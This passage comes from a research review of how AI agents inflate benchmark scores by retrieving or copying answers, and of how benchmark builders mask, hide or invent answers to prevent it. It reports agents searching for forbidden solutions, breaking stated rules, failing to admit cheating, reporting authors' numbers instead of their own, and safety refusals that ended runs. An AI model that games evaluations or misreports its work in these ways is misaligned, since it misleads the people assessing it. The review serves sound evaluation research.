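Retrieval rate and score inflation are therefore different quantities. If $S$ is the score with the answers available, $r$ is the share of successes that involved retrieval, and $p$ is the share of those tasks that the agent would have solved anyway, then

$$\text{inflation}=S\,r\,(1-p).$$

For Opus 4.8 Max, $S$ is 87.1, $r$ is 0.63 and $p$ is about 0.74, which reproduces the 14-point inflation. If the agent could have solved only a fifth of the tasks where it retrieved the answer, the same retrieval rate would have inflated its score by 44 points. The inflation measures how far a benchmark overstates an agent's ability, but not whether a particular submission was the agent's own work. That depends on whether the agent retrieved the answer in that run, even when $p$ is high.

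The 14 points may also reflect faults in the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and judged 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while software engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

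Some of the broken tasks have tests that require details the instructions never mention. An agent that writes its own correct repair can fail such a test, while one that copies the official fix will pass. When Cursor closed the network, scores on these tasks could therefore have fallen even if the agent was able to repair the software. If 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a score of 87.1 must include at least 17 points from broken ones. Some of those points may have been earned without copying, because other broken tasks have tests that check too little and are easy to pass. Still, the 14-point drop is only a rough measure of how much the ordinary score overstated the agent's ability.

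### Telling the agent not to look

An instruction takes almost no effort to add and can be combined with any of the other options. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested its effect on 22 models, using 23 security puzzles from Cybench. The agents had web search throughout. In one condition, they got no instruction about cheating. In another, they got a short instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for its solution. In the third, they got a longer warning with a list of forbidden actions and a statement that monitors would fail any run that included one.

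This produced 1,518 traces. A language model audited each one, a program searched it for suspicious patterns, and people settled the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues left out one model's 23 runs under the short instruction because the model mostly stopped without attempting the puzzles.

| | No instruction | Short instruction | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
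| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Runs that passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Runs that passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The instructions clearly helped, but the agents in the first column had a search tool and no instruction against using it. Their searches count as cheating under CAISI's definition, though they broke no stated rule. The audit also counted a search for the solution as an attempt even if it found nothing.

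Kouremetis and colleagues count the whole gap between 41.5 and 26.1 per cent as inflation from cheating. This assumes that an agent couldn't have solved any puzzle it cheated on, which confuses the two quantities from Cursor's study. When the instructions discouraged cheating, honest passes rose to 36.0 and 34.4 per cent, so the inflation was probably nearer 5 to 7 points than 15. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, passed 19 puzzles with no instruction, 11 of them by cheating. With the short instruction it passed 20 and cheated on none.

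Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's total could vary by about 4 out of 23 by chance. The averages are therefore much more reliable than the results for single models. For example, Opus 4.8 passed only 14 puzzles under the detailed warning. The warning may have made it too cautious, or the result may be mostly luck.

The instructions worked better against web searches than against other shortcuts. Between the first condition and the last, runs with a forbidden web search fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent looked for the answer in its own test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched their environment only after getting the detailed warning. The increase is small, but it suggests that files should still be kept separate when there is a rule about the internet. In seven runs under the detailed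 warning, agents mentioned the rule in their reasoning and then broke it.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested instructions on a wider range of work. They planted an opportunity to cheat in each task and counted how often agents tried to use it. In the mathematics category, the agent had to prove an open conjecture and could find a file that supposedly contained the proof. In the biology category, it had to design a protein and could find a colleague's designs. The prompts made clear that the agent should do the work itself, but mostly didn't forbid particular shortcuts.

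Phan and colleagues then gave four of the agents a one-line reminder. Each cell below gives the percentage rate without a reminder, with a reminder that the agent should do its own work, and with a reminder not to cheat. The average covers ten categories, one of which measures flattery on a different scale.

| Agent | Average | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 / 4 / 3 | 90 / 0 / 5 | 70 / 0 / 0 |
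| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 / 16 / 13 | 92 / 45 / 60 | 35 / 0 / 10 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 / 22 / 17 | 82 / 25 / 30 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 / 80 / 59 | 98 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

A one-line rule nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra but had little or no effect on cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Test builders therefore can't assume that a rule that works on one agent will work on another.

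These rates measure how readily agents take an opportunity to cheat, and they may be higher than on ordinary tasks. The checker in the biology category accepts only the planted designs, so it repeatedly rejects the work of an honest agent. Other wording in the prompt can also affect cheating. Phan and colleagues repeated an earlier chess experiment in which agents could get forbidden help from a chess program. The original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do by itself. When Phan and colleagues changed this to playing "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90 to 15 per cent. Jain similarly found that attempts to retrieve fixes increased when Cursor told agents to keep working without stopping. A builder who demands an exact match with a published result could unintentionally have the same effect.

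Adams and colleagues also tried an instruction against copying on a version of Poolside's model that was especially prone to it. The instruction reduced the copying but did not end it. They still consider it useful because an agent that has been told what is allowed can't have misunderstood the rules, which makes it fair to penalize the agent for copying.

Asking agents afterwards whether they followed the rules is a poor way to enforce them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat on its security tests, often by searching for solutions. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that instructions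 such as not looking up answers online sometimes work well, but smarter agents may find new ways around them.

### From code and security to science

The measurements from Cursor, Poolside and OpenAI concern coding, and those from AISI and from Kouremetis and colleagues concern security. CheatBench includes mathematics and biology, but its shortcuts are planted, mostly in files rather than on the open web. The biomedical searches are closer to science, although answering a question about an abstract is a much smaller task than repeating an analysis.

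Agents very probably look up answers on scientific tasks too. Shao and colleagues flagged 67 per cent of the passing runs on Frontier Science, mostly for copying from the source paper. That is close to the 63 per cent in Cursor's audit, though the two audits used different criteria.

The amount of inflation probably doesn't carry over to harder tasks. Opus 4.8 Max could have solved most of the coding tasks unaided, so retrieval added relatively little to its score. On *Collider-Bench*, even the best model met the accuracy threshold on only three of the ten tasks. There, $p$ would be low, and an agent that copied freely could gain far more than 14 points.

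Copying is also harder to detect in science. A copied software fix usually matches the original line by line, which is how Cursor's auditor could recognise it. An answer such as "137 stars" is the same whether the agent counted them or read the number in the paper's abstract.

The evidence on instructions comes from tasks in which the forbidden act is fairly clear. An agent solving a security puzzle has no honest reason to read the published solution. In many scientific tasks, the agent has to read the paper, so whoever writes the rule must specify which parts of it and which related records the agent may use. Adams and colleagues found a borderline case even in coding, where an agent studied a small public program that resembled its task but was not the answer. They were unwilling to call this cheating, because adapting a solution to a similar problem is a normal engineering skill. Scientists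 normally do this too, so an instruction that works well on security puzzles may be harder to follow and enforce in science.

A builder could directly measure how much retrieved answers inflate scores on scientific tasks by repeating Cursor's comparison. Agents would attempt the same analyses with and without web access, and the software and data they need would already be installed in both cases. An audit of the runs with web access would show how often agents retrieved the answers, and the difference between the two scores would give an estimate of the inflation.

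## Tasks whose answers cannot be looked up

An agent on an open network has more routes to a published number than a builder can block. The builder can instead change the task so that there is no answer to find, or so that the agent doesn't know where to look. For the star-counting task, she could disguise the source by masking the number 137 in the paper or by describing the survey without naming it. She could also use brightness measurements that nobody has published and count the dimming stars herself. Or she could write a program that generates artificial stars and makes a known number of them dim.

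Models can't recall the answers to tasks built on unpublished measurements or artificial stars, as long as the builder keeps those answers private. A model may still recall the answer to a disguised task if it read the original paper in training.

| Method | Can the agent look up the answer? | Can the model recall it from training? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise a published study | Yes, if it works out which study it is | Yes | Somebody has to check what agents searched for |
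| Use unpublished measurements | No | No, until somebody releases them | New laboratory work for every task |
| Simulate a world with new laws | No, if the laws stay private | No, on the same condition | Success may not carry over to real science |

### Masking the numbers in a paper

To mask the answers in ReplicationBench's astrophysics papers, Ye and colleagues split each paper into roughly paragraph-sized chunks. They give a language model each chunk with the abstract, the tasks and the expected answers, and ask it to return the chunk unchanged except for a placeholder wherever an answer appears. They then ask a language model to search the masked paper for values that would help with the tasks. The process costs less than $5 per paper.

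The table shows each model's usual score, its score when Ye and colleagues left the answers in the papers, and the share of tasks it guessed correctly without running code. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Score, masked | Score, unmasked | Right by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 | 46 | 8.1 |
| o3 | 16 | 24 | 8.3 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 23 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 22 | 6.0 |
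| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22 | 19 | 5.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19 | 16 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 16 | 1.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than doubled its score, although the prompt told agents to submit "None" if they couldn't compute a result. Three models did not improve. The prompt also warned that the stated results might be wrong, which may have made those models even less likely to use them. The unmasked scores come from single runs, so the smaller gains are less certain.

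The last column shows what masking can't fix. Ye and colleagues believe that leakage is not a concern in their setup. That seems right for GPT-5, which guessed correctly on about a tenth as many tasks as it solved. It is less clear for o3, whose guessing rate is half its score. But some of o3's correct guesses may reflect general knowledge of astrophysics rather than memory of the paper, and o3 may have done the computation on the same tasks in its full runs.

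### Hiding which study a task comes from

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that withholds the whole source paper and has agents predict the results of laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Its 100 public tasks come from 85 papers that Nature Portfolio journals published online between January 2025 and August 2026. In each task, the agent gets the procedure and a list of 4 to 362 experiments, and ranks them by measured outcome. One task lists 13 versions of a copper-catalysed reaction that differ only in one additive, and the agent ranks them by yield.

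The agent has eight hours, a GPU and web access, and it can read background literature or run simulations. After the agent submits a ranking file and stops, the grader reads the file in a separate container that holds the measured values and has no network connection. The grader ignores the agent's written report, and no language model is used in scoring, so an agent can't raise its score by describing its work persuasively.

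The score is the Spearman correlation between the submitted and measured rankings. For $n$ experiments without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the submitted and measured rank of experiment $i$. A perfect ranking scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. If an agent ranks five experiments correctly except that it swaps the first two and the last two, the squared differences add up to 4 and the score is $1-24/120=0.8$. For tasks with several groups of experiments, the score is a weighted average over the groups.

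Short rankings can be right by luck. A random ranking of four experiments, for example, has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. Tu and colleagues therefore calculate a chance threshold for each task, which is the score that only 5 per cent of random rankings exceed. The median threshold across tasks is 0.44. On the copper task the threshold is 0.47, and one run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75.

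Tu and colleagues disguise the source of the experiments by giving them neutral labels, describing them all with the same template, and shuffling them. The agent isn't told which study they come from. To check the shuffling, the team scored the order in which each task lists its experiments as if it were an agent's ranking. These scores averaged 0.03 and beat the chance threshold on 6 of the 100 tasks, as random rankings would. The team also avoided series in which the outcome rises or falls steadily with one setting, such as concentration, because an agent could rank those by extending the trend.

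The disguise can't hide the scientific details, because an agent needs the exact compounds, temperatures and methods to make a sensible prediction. But the same details make a good search query, and they may also trigger the model's recall of a paper in its training data.

### An information policy that relies on the agent

Tu and colleagues cover this gap with an information policy:

- The agent may not use the source study, its supplementary material or its data.
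- It may not use results from the same type of experiment, whether it finds them online or remembers them, or a predictor fitted to such results.
- It must make all searches and downloads through audited tools, which keep a record.
- If a permitted search turns up a forbidden result, it must stop searching and predicting, and record which step exposed the result without repeating it.
- It must disclose any results it notices itself remembering.

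The audited tools record requests without blocking them. The logs contain 38,152 calls to the tools and no refusals. Almost a quarter of the scored runs also sent at least one request outside these tools, mostly to download software.

The team tested 13 configurations, each a combination of a model, a harness and a reasoning effort setting, and ran each once on every task. That gave 1,300 public runs, of which 1,155 produced a ranking the team could score. A program then searched the output of every tool for the source study's title, its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and similar markers. It flagged 110 runs. A flag means only that a tool returned an identifier, possibly as one line in a list of search results, not that the agent opened or used the study. No agent requested a source study by its DOI.

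Recollections were much more common. Agents disclosed some memory of results in 42 per cent of the scored runs. They named the source study in only 42 runs, on 34 tasks, so most of these memories were probably vague or about similar experiments. Runs with a disclosed recollection scored within 0.02 of those without one, after adjusting for task and configuration.

### How much leakage the scores allow

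Tu and colleagues compared each run with other configurations on the same task, then compared the flagged and unflagged runs of each configuration. Flagged runs scored 0.053 higher on average (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.112). The interval just excludes zero, but a permutation test gives $P=0.094$, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. It is therefore unclear whether flagged runs had any advantage. They beat the chance threshold about as often as unflagged runs on the same tasks (41 against 42 per cent).

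Even if the advantage is real and comes entirely from copying, it is small. An agent that copied the published ranking would score close to 1, and the average score is about 0.33, so copying would add roughly 0.67 to a run's score. An average gain of 0.053 across the 101 flagged runs with scores would then mean that about 8 of them had copied, or about 17 at the upper end of the interval. That much copying would raise the average of all 1,155 scored runs by 0.005 to 0.01, which is much less than the difference of 0.14 to 0.29 between the better and worse configurations.

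The highest scores support the same conclusion. Only eight flagged runs scored above 0.9, all on tasks with at most 14 experiments, where luck affects the score more. Copying a complete ranking would score at least 0.956 on any task, so no flagged run can have done so on a task with more than 14 experiments.

These calculations cover only exposure that left an identifier in a tool's output. A review article or database might give the results without naming the source in a form the program recognises, and the audit does not record requests made outside the audited tools. One comparison suggests that the program misses a good deal. It flagged one of 100 official runs of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. When Tu and colleagues ran that configuration 145 more times on 29 of the tasks, the model stopped under the information policy in 20 of those runs. Forbidden results, which include those of similar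 experiments, probably turn up far more often than identifiers of the source study.

The comparison of flagged and unflagged runs also can't measure recall that the models share. If every model recalled the same paper, they would all do well on that task and none would stand out. But frequent shared recall would push the average score well above 0.33. It would also bring the models' rankings closer to the measurements than to one another, because the models would share the right answer and differ only in their mistakes. Tu and colleagues found the opposite. The average correlation was 0.52 between configurations and 0.33 with the measurements. The models seem to share assumptions more than answers. For example, they tend to predict that an outcome rises or falls steadily with temperature or concentration, even when it doesn't.

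### What the safeguards cost

Because an agent must stop when it finds a forbidden result, some runs end without a usable ranking. This happened in ten of the official public runs and in six of the 20 repeated runs that stopped. The stops were concentrated on a few tasks, and on four of the 29 tasks the agent stopped in three of its five attempts. An agent can hardly do background reading for these tasks without finding a forbidden result.

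The other 14 stopped runs each submitted a provisional ranking, which Tu and colleagues scored. Stopping lowered the score by 0.054 on average, with an interval that includes zero. On one chemistry task, however, the runs that stopped scored 0.389 lower than those that finished.

The rule also puts honest agents at a disadvantage. The grader never receives the flags, and Tu and colleagues did not exclude or rescore any run because of an exposure. An agent that finds a forbidden result and continues keeps its full score, while one that obeys the rule has to stop and submit whatever draft it has. Often it has none, because five of the 13 configurations typically wrote their first complete ranking only after more than 80 per cent of the run had passed. A builder could reduce this loss by requiring a complete draft before the first search, so that the grader would have something to score that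 the exposure couldn't have affected.

Hiding the grader also led agents to submit 94 rankings in formats that it rejected. Some submissions listed the experiments under "item_ids" instead of "order", and others nested the groups differently than the grader required. The rankings themselves were intact, and a short script recovered all 94. The original rule scores a missing or unreadable file as −1, so ByteDance's Doubao, with 33 files rejected, averaged −0.126. With those files recovered, it averaged 0.315. A format check during the run, as suggested earlier for Collider-Bench, could have prevented these failures.

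### Measurements that nobody has released

Structural biologists have long tested predictions against unreleased measurements. In CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, organisers give research groups the sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional structures are not yet public. The groups submit predicted structures, and the organisers compare them with the measured ones. Tu and colleagues credit CASP and similar challenges with establishing the principle that the answer must stay hidden until scoring. The measured structures can be published once the predictions are in, which lets anyone check the scores but means that each round needs new proteins.

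*Science Prediction Universe* includes 16 private tasks of this kind. Partner laboratories ran four series of experiments and have published none of the results:

- eight tasks on variants of nanobodies, which are small antibodies, that bind a coronavirus protein
- three tasks on the conditions for organic reactions
- two tasks on battery electrolytes
- three tasks on variants of magrolimab, an antibody against a human protein.

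Twelve of the 13 configurations ranked these experiments significantly better than chance. The exception was Claude Fable 5.1, which completed only two of the tasks because safety refusals ended the rest. This is good evidence that agents can predict some laboratory results without having seen them.

The private tasks also provide a rough check on the public scores, which should be higher than the private ones if leakage inflated them substantially. The eleven configurations with at least eleven scored private tasks averaged 0.33 on those tasks and 0.32 on the public ones. However, Tu and colleagues chose most of the public tasks partly by difficulty, judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's pilot scores, and used no model scores to choose the private ones. If the private tasks are easier, the averages could be similar even with some inflation of the public scores. Astra scored lower on the private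 tasks at both effort levels (0.30 versus 0.43 on the public tasks, and 0.32 versus 0.41), but with only 12 scored private tasks at each level, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Tu and colleagues describe the private setting as completely free of retrieval and contamination from training. That holds for the particular measurements, but a model may have learned values for the same quantities from other sources. All 13 configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when they ranked ten battery solvents by the conductivity of a standard salt solution. Other laboratories have probably measured some of the same solutions. The policy forbids using their values, but nothing prevents a model from recalling them. A measurement on a new antibody variant is safer, since nobody else is likely to have made that variant.

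The private set is also too small to rank the models. Refusals ended 47 of the 208 private runs, some pairs of configurations share only one scored task, and no pair differs detectably. More tasks would help, but each requires laboratory work. Outsiders can't inspect the private tasks for the kinds of mistakes described in earlier sections. CASP avoids this problem by releasing each answer after using it once.

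### Worlds with invented laws

A simulated world can supply new answers without a laboratory. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds in which particles obey unusual laws. In some, gravity fades faster with distance than in reality. In others, the force periodically reverses direction, or invisible particles pull on the visible ones.

The agent knows only that the laws may differ from those of our universe. It works in rounds:

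1. It chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them.
2. A simulator computes their paths under the hidden law and returns the positions and velocities with some noise.
3. The agent revises its hypothesis and plans the next experiment.
4. When its rounds run out, it submits a program that implements the law and a short explanation in words.

The reference values are the paths of other particles, which the simulator generates from the same law. To pass, the agent's program must predict these paths with a normalised error below 0.1, and the agent's explanation must score at least 9 out of 10 when a language model grades it against an expert's scoring guide. The best agents passed about half of the worlds but consistently failed those with hidden structure, such as invisible particles.

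How well this prevents a model from answering from memory depends on how unusual the laws are. Wiemann and colleagues contrast their worlds with NewtonBench, an earlier benchmark that alters familiar laws but, they say, keeps the general form of the equations. An agent tested on NewtonBench could recall the form from a textbook and only need to fit the constants. Physicists have also studied some of the forces in *DiscoverPhysics*, so a model's knowledge still helps it think of candidate laws. But the agent won't find the law of a given world in any paper and has to work it out by experiment.

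This advantage lasts only as long as the worlds stay private. Wiemann and colleagues published the definitions and scoring guides for 11 worlds and withheld the other 11. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which uses three of the public worlds to test a new agent, already mentions that two worlds share a "central-law-plus-global-term structure". A model that trained on that sentence, or found it in a search, would have a useful hint. Replacing a world is much easier than replacing a laboratory measurement, since the builder needs only a new equation and a new scoring guide. The builder also has to keep the agent from reading the simulator's code, which contains the law.

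*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) gives agents even less information. They can move objects and build tools in simulated worlds with altered physical laws, but they get no research task and no hint that anything is unusual. Only one of twelve models made any discoveries. Other agents then use unanswered questions from earlier explorations to change the scenes, so new problems can be added without human work. According to the paper, discoveries about altered laws are easy to evaluate because the builder knows the answer, but many real scientific questions have no established answer to compare with.

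### Simulators of real systems

A task that uses an interactive simulator may still have a known answer. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 26 environments, most of which simulate real systems such as a fusion reactor, an Antarctic ice shelf or a worm's nervous system. In one task, different models of heat flow predict different power outputs for the same reactor, and the agent has to run experiments to find out why. It submits an explanation, a program that makes predictions, and a log of its experiments.

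Human scientists have already published partial answers to these problems. Some of the hidden test data come from the original studies and some from the simulators. Geng and colleagues allow web search but block access to the research behind each problem and to sites that collect papers. They acknowledge that the models may still have seen the research in training.

The scores suggest that agents did not simply recall the published explanations. Geng and colleagues test the programs and also check what each explanation can account for, using 306 questions written with experts in the six fields. The human scientists' explanations answered 69.7 per cent of the questions. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 42.4 per cent. An agent that remembered the published explanations should have come much closer to the human figure. The best agents nearly matched the humans on predictive accuracy,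 with 47.4 against 48.8 per cent. Recall could explain part of that, but the experts who read the experiment logs saw another cause. In one task, for example, the agent adjusted the strength of a neural connection until the output fitted, then presented the fitted value as a mechanism.

Part of the 42.4 per cent may be due to the judges, which are also language-model agents and can run further experiments in the simulator to decide whether an explanation supports an answer. When Geng and colleagues denied the judges access to the simulator, Fable 5.1's result fell to 22.7 per cent.

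Geng and colleagues also measured how much an agent gains from seeing the scoring questions. When they reran Fable 5.1 with the questions added to the instructions for two tasks, the part of its overall score that comes from those questions rose by 32.5 percentage points on the neuroscience task and by 15.8 on the fusion task. The questions contain no reference values, so an agent can gain this much from the scoring criteria alone.

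## When a number counts as the agent's own result

An agent asked to reproduce a published paper could copy the result, which isn't possible when the answer is an unpublished measurement or an invented law. Builders of reproduction benchmarks therefore need a rule for which numbers count as the agent's own. The usual rule is that the agent may take methods, definitions and inputs from public sources but must compute the submitted value itself.

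This clearly excludes an agent that copies 137 from the star-counting paper. It is harder to apply to an agent that counts 151 stars, reads the paper's count of 137, and then finds a reason to exclude 14.

### A benchmark that gives the answer away

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tell the agent the answer at the start. Their benchmark covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and they fix one target result per paper before any agent runs. For a paper on SharpZO, a method of adapting models that link images with text, the target is an accuracy of 79.42 per cent on a set of satellite images. The agent gets the target value, the paper, and links to any code, data and trained models its authors released. It has to work out the exact configuration behind the target value from the paper.

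A run succeeds if it comes within the tolerance "from an experiment it ran itself". If the paper states no tolerance, Salunkhe and colleagues allow 5 per cent of the value. The agent may take any faithful route, including running the authors' code. How much it has to do depends on what the authors released:

- **Run:** code, data and weights (the numbers that a trained model has learned) are available, so the agent only has to evaluate the model.
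- **Retrain:** the weights are missing, so the agent trains the model first.
- **Reimplement:** the code is missing, so the agent writes it from the paper.

Because the target isn't hidden, the score depends on where the agent's number came from. An auditing model flags breaks in provenance, including numbers repeated from the paper's text, constants written into the code, old output files presented as new results, fabricated results, cherry-picked metrics, and measurements on the wrong dataset or at the wrong scale. A high-severity flag sets the score to zero, as does "a retrieved benchmark answer the graded value runs through". This wording suggests that finding an answer doesn't disqualify an agent if its number doesn't depend on that answer.

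Salunkhe and colleagues also identified a failure called "Echoed a shipped number" in 9 of 400 attempts. The agent runs the right experiment and misses the target, then finds a passing number in the authors' files and reports that instead.

### A counterfactual test

Suppose a paper comes with a file that lists the accuracies from three training runs, 79.1, 79.4 and 79.7. An agent that averages them and submits 79.4 has run code and done the arithmetic correctly, but it has reproduced only the averaging. It would have got the same result from that file even if all three training runs had been done incorrectly.

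This suggests a general test. Suppose the original researchers made a mistake in the steps that the task requires the agent to carry out, so that every published record of the outcome is wrong. If the agent's number would be wrong in the same way, it is not the agent's own result.

A hypothetical paper reports 79.4 per cent for a method that actually achieves 74. Its authors accidentally evaluated the wrong saved model, and the error carried through to the paper's results file, table and abstract. The data, released code and description of the method are all sound. The table in this section shows what four agents might submit in this case and two others.

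| What the agent does | Paper reports 79.4, truth is 74 | Paper reports 74, truth is 74 | Paper reports 79.4, truth is 79.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and evaluates a model | 74.2 | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| Averages the authors' results file | 79.4 | 74.0 | 79.4 |
| Makes up a plausible number | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Trains models with different settings until one agrees with the paper | 79.1 | 74.2 | 79.2 |

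An agent's own result should stay the same between the first two situations, where only the published value differs, and change between the first and the last, where only the truth differs. Only the agent that trains and evaluates a model meets both conditions. Independence from the paper isn't enough, because the invented 77.0 is independent of the paper but also of the truth.

When the paper is right, three of the four agents submit almost the same number. The evaluator can't tell those three apart by score, so someone has to check how each one got its number.

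When the paper is wrong, scoring agents by their agreement with it favours the wrong one. With a 5 per cent tolerance, RECLAIM would accept anything from 75.4 to 83.4, so the honest result of 74.2 would miss and the averaged 79.4 would match unless the auditor noticed where it came from. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. In 76 of their 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful analysis but got a result outside the tolerance, and they can't tell its mistakes from ordinary variation between random seeds and computers. They add that only an exhaustive human reproduction would separate agents' errors from errors in the papers.

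A number can pass the test and still be wrong. If the mistake had been in the released evaluation script, an agent that ran the script would also have got 79.4. That number would be the agent's own result, because it would have changed if someone had fixed the script, but it would repeat the authors' error. This matters for RECLAIM, where 58 of the 73 successful runs used the authors' main script. Such a run shows that the released code gives the reported number, which is weaker than showing that the method gives it.

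Whether a number counts as the agent's own result also depends on where the agent's work is supposed to begin. An agent in the Run group may use the authors' weights because the task doesn't require training. If it did, the weights would be a record of a step the agent had to perform. Some authors release a file of the model's predictions for each image, which is an intermediate case. An agent that scores those predictions would catch a mistake in the averaging but not a badly trained model. The counterfactual test doesn't determine which of these files the agent may start from, so the builder has to decide.

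### Cases with a clear answer

If an agent takes its bin edges from a public table, the yields it computes are still its own result, because the edges define the question and a mistake in the paper's event counts would not change them. The record that lists the edges may also list the paper's yields, but the agent's yields still count as its own unless the listed ones influence what it submits.

**A published cross section.** The agent has to multiply its simulated fractions by a cross section, the rate at which collisions produce a given process. *Collider-Bench* supplies a program that calculates these rates, and notes that published yields may rest on more precise calculations than an event generator provides. Using a published theoretical rate is therefore sound practice, and a mistake in the original paper's event selection would not affect that rate. But if the agent works backwards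 and picks the rate that makes its total agree with the paper's, the total no longer counts as its own result, because the rate was derived from the published answer.

Values read off a plot do not count as the agent's own result, because if the plot were wrong, the submission would be too. The task asked for a simulation, so the values fail even if the agent put real effort into measuring the bars and small reading errors make its numbers look independent.

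If an agent rescales its results to match the total in the paper, the proportions count as its own result but the total does not. Suppose its simulation gives 3, 6, 6 and 12 events, and the paper reports 18 in all. The agent multiplies each bin by two thirds and submits 2, 4, 4 and 8. Had the paper reported 36, the agent would have submitted 4, 8, 8 and 16. The submitted total changes with the paper's total, but the ratio of 1 to 2 to 2 to 4 comes from the simulation either way. The rescaling would be harmless in the variant of Collider-Bench that scores only the shape of the histogram, but in the main tasks it gives the agent the total, which is the quantity agents most often get wrong.

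### Cases that remain unclear

Interpolation is harder to judge. Suppose a paper predicts 12 events for a particle of 1700 GeV and 8 for one of 1800 GeV, and the task asks about 1750 GeV. The agent runs no simulation and submits 9.8, the geometric mean. A misprint in the paper's value at 1750 GeV would not change the agent's number. But a mistake in the paper's event selection would probably affect all three values, and therefore the 9.8, so the number is not the agent's own.

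If the neighbouring values came from a different group with its own detector, the mistake would not carry over. The 9.8 would then be a real prediction, although based on other people's results. Whether it counts depends on what the benchmark is for. Collider-Bench excludes it because the yields must come from the agent's own simulation and analysis. *Science Prediction Universe* lets agents predict in many ways, so Tu and colleagues needed their explicit ban on results from the same type of experiment.

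An agent that submits a number it remembers has copied it. But an agent may remember the number and still do the work, and the memory may affect which of its own results it distrusts. Nobody can remove the memory to see whether the submission would change. Tu and colleagues require agents to disclose what they remember, but an agent can't disclose a memory it doesn't notice.

A tester could check whether a number in the workspace influences what agents submit by changing it. For example, she could replace 79.4 with 83.1 in half of the agents' copies of the paper and see whether those agents' submissions move towards 83.1. This would take many runs, since honest results also vary, and it wouldn't work if agents could find the original paper online. It might also expose some agents that remember the published value. An agent probably does if it submits 79.4 when its copy gives 83.1 and its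 experiment gives 74.

Adjusting parameters until the output agrees with the paper ranges from reasonable to worthless. Papers leave out settings, so an agent has to choose them. If it tries several values for one missing setting and keeps the one that best matches a single reported accuracy, the match is almost no evidence that the rest of its analysis is right. If the paper reports results for four bins and the agent chooses the setting to match one, the other three could still disagree.

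Agents can get much the same effect without changing any setting. Suppose the method averages 74 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 point between random seeds, and a run needs 75.4 to match the paper. Each attempt has about an 8 per cent chance of matching it, but an agent that keeps the best of ten has a 57 per cent chance. The reported number would come from a real, fully recorded experiment, but it would be misleading without the other nine results. Salunkhe and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the top score to a result that depends on randomness only if the agent averaged it over several runs or used a fixed seed.

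### Checking against the published value

A scientist who rebuilds a published analysis normally validates her output by comparing it with the published result, since a disagreement usually points to a mistake. Collider-Bench requires a blind prediction, so the same comparison would leak the hidden answer to the agent.

Suppose an agent gets 74.2, sees that the paper reports 79.4, and looks for a mistake. It finds that it has been resizing the images incorrectly, fixes this, and gets 79.3. The correction is valid, but if the paper had reported 74, the agent would have stopped at 74.2 and left the mistake in. The submitted number therefore depends partly on the published one, because the agent used the published number to decide when to stop looking. Agents that check their work this way tend to miss errors that move their results closer to the published ones.

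When validating an analysis, a scientist can correct it against a published value because they will go on to use the analysis on something new. A scored run ends with the comparison, and if the agent has already used the published value to correct its analysis, agreement with that value is no longer much of a test.

An agent can avoid the conflict by checking against a different published number. RECLAIM counts it as an error when an agent writes its own version of a method and never checks any part of it against an outside reference, most often the paper's figure for a simpler baseline method. This was the agents' most common error, occurring in 63 of the 400 attempts. An agent that uses the baseline figure to correct its code, and only then runs the full method, hasn't used the target, so its result still passes the counterfactual test. The check isn't perfect, since the same mistake could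 affect both rows of the paper's table.

In one run, an agent's version of the baseline scored 54.21 per cent, while the paper reported 61.4. The agent kept building on this baseline, and its version of the full method reached 40.82 per cent against a target of 65.9. Salunkhe and colleagues use this run to illustrate the error, but the agent had printed its baseline score next to the paper's, so it had made the comparison and failed to act on it.

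Agents can't debug this way against the graded value when a benchmark hides the target, but a good score is then some evidence of skill even before anyone reads the trace. In RECLAIM, where agents know the target, a match means little until the auditor has traced where the number came from. Knowing the target doesn't make the benchmark easy, since agents still reproduced only 73 of the 400 results.

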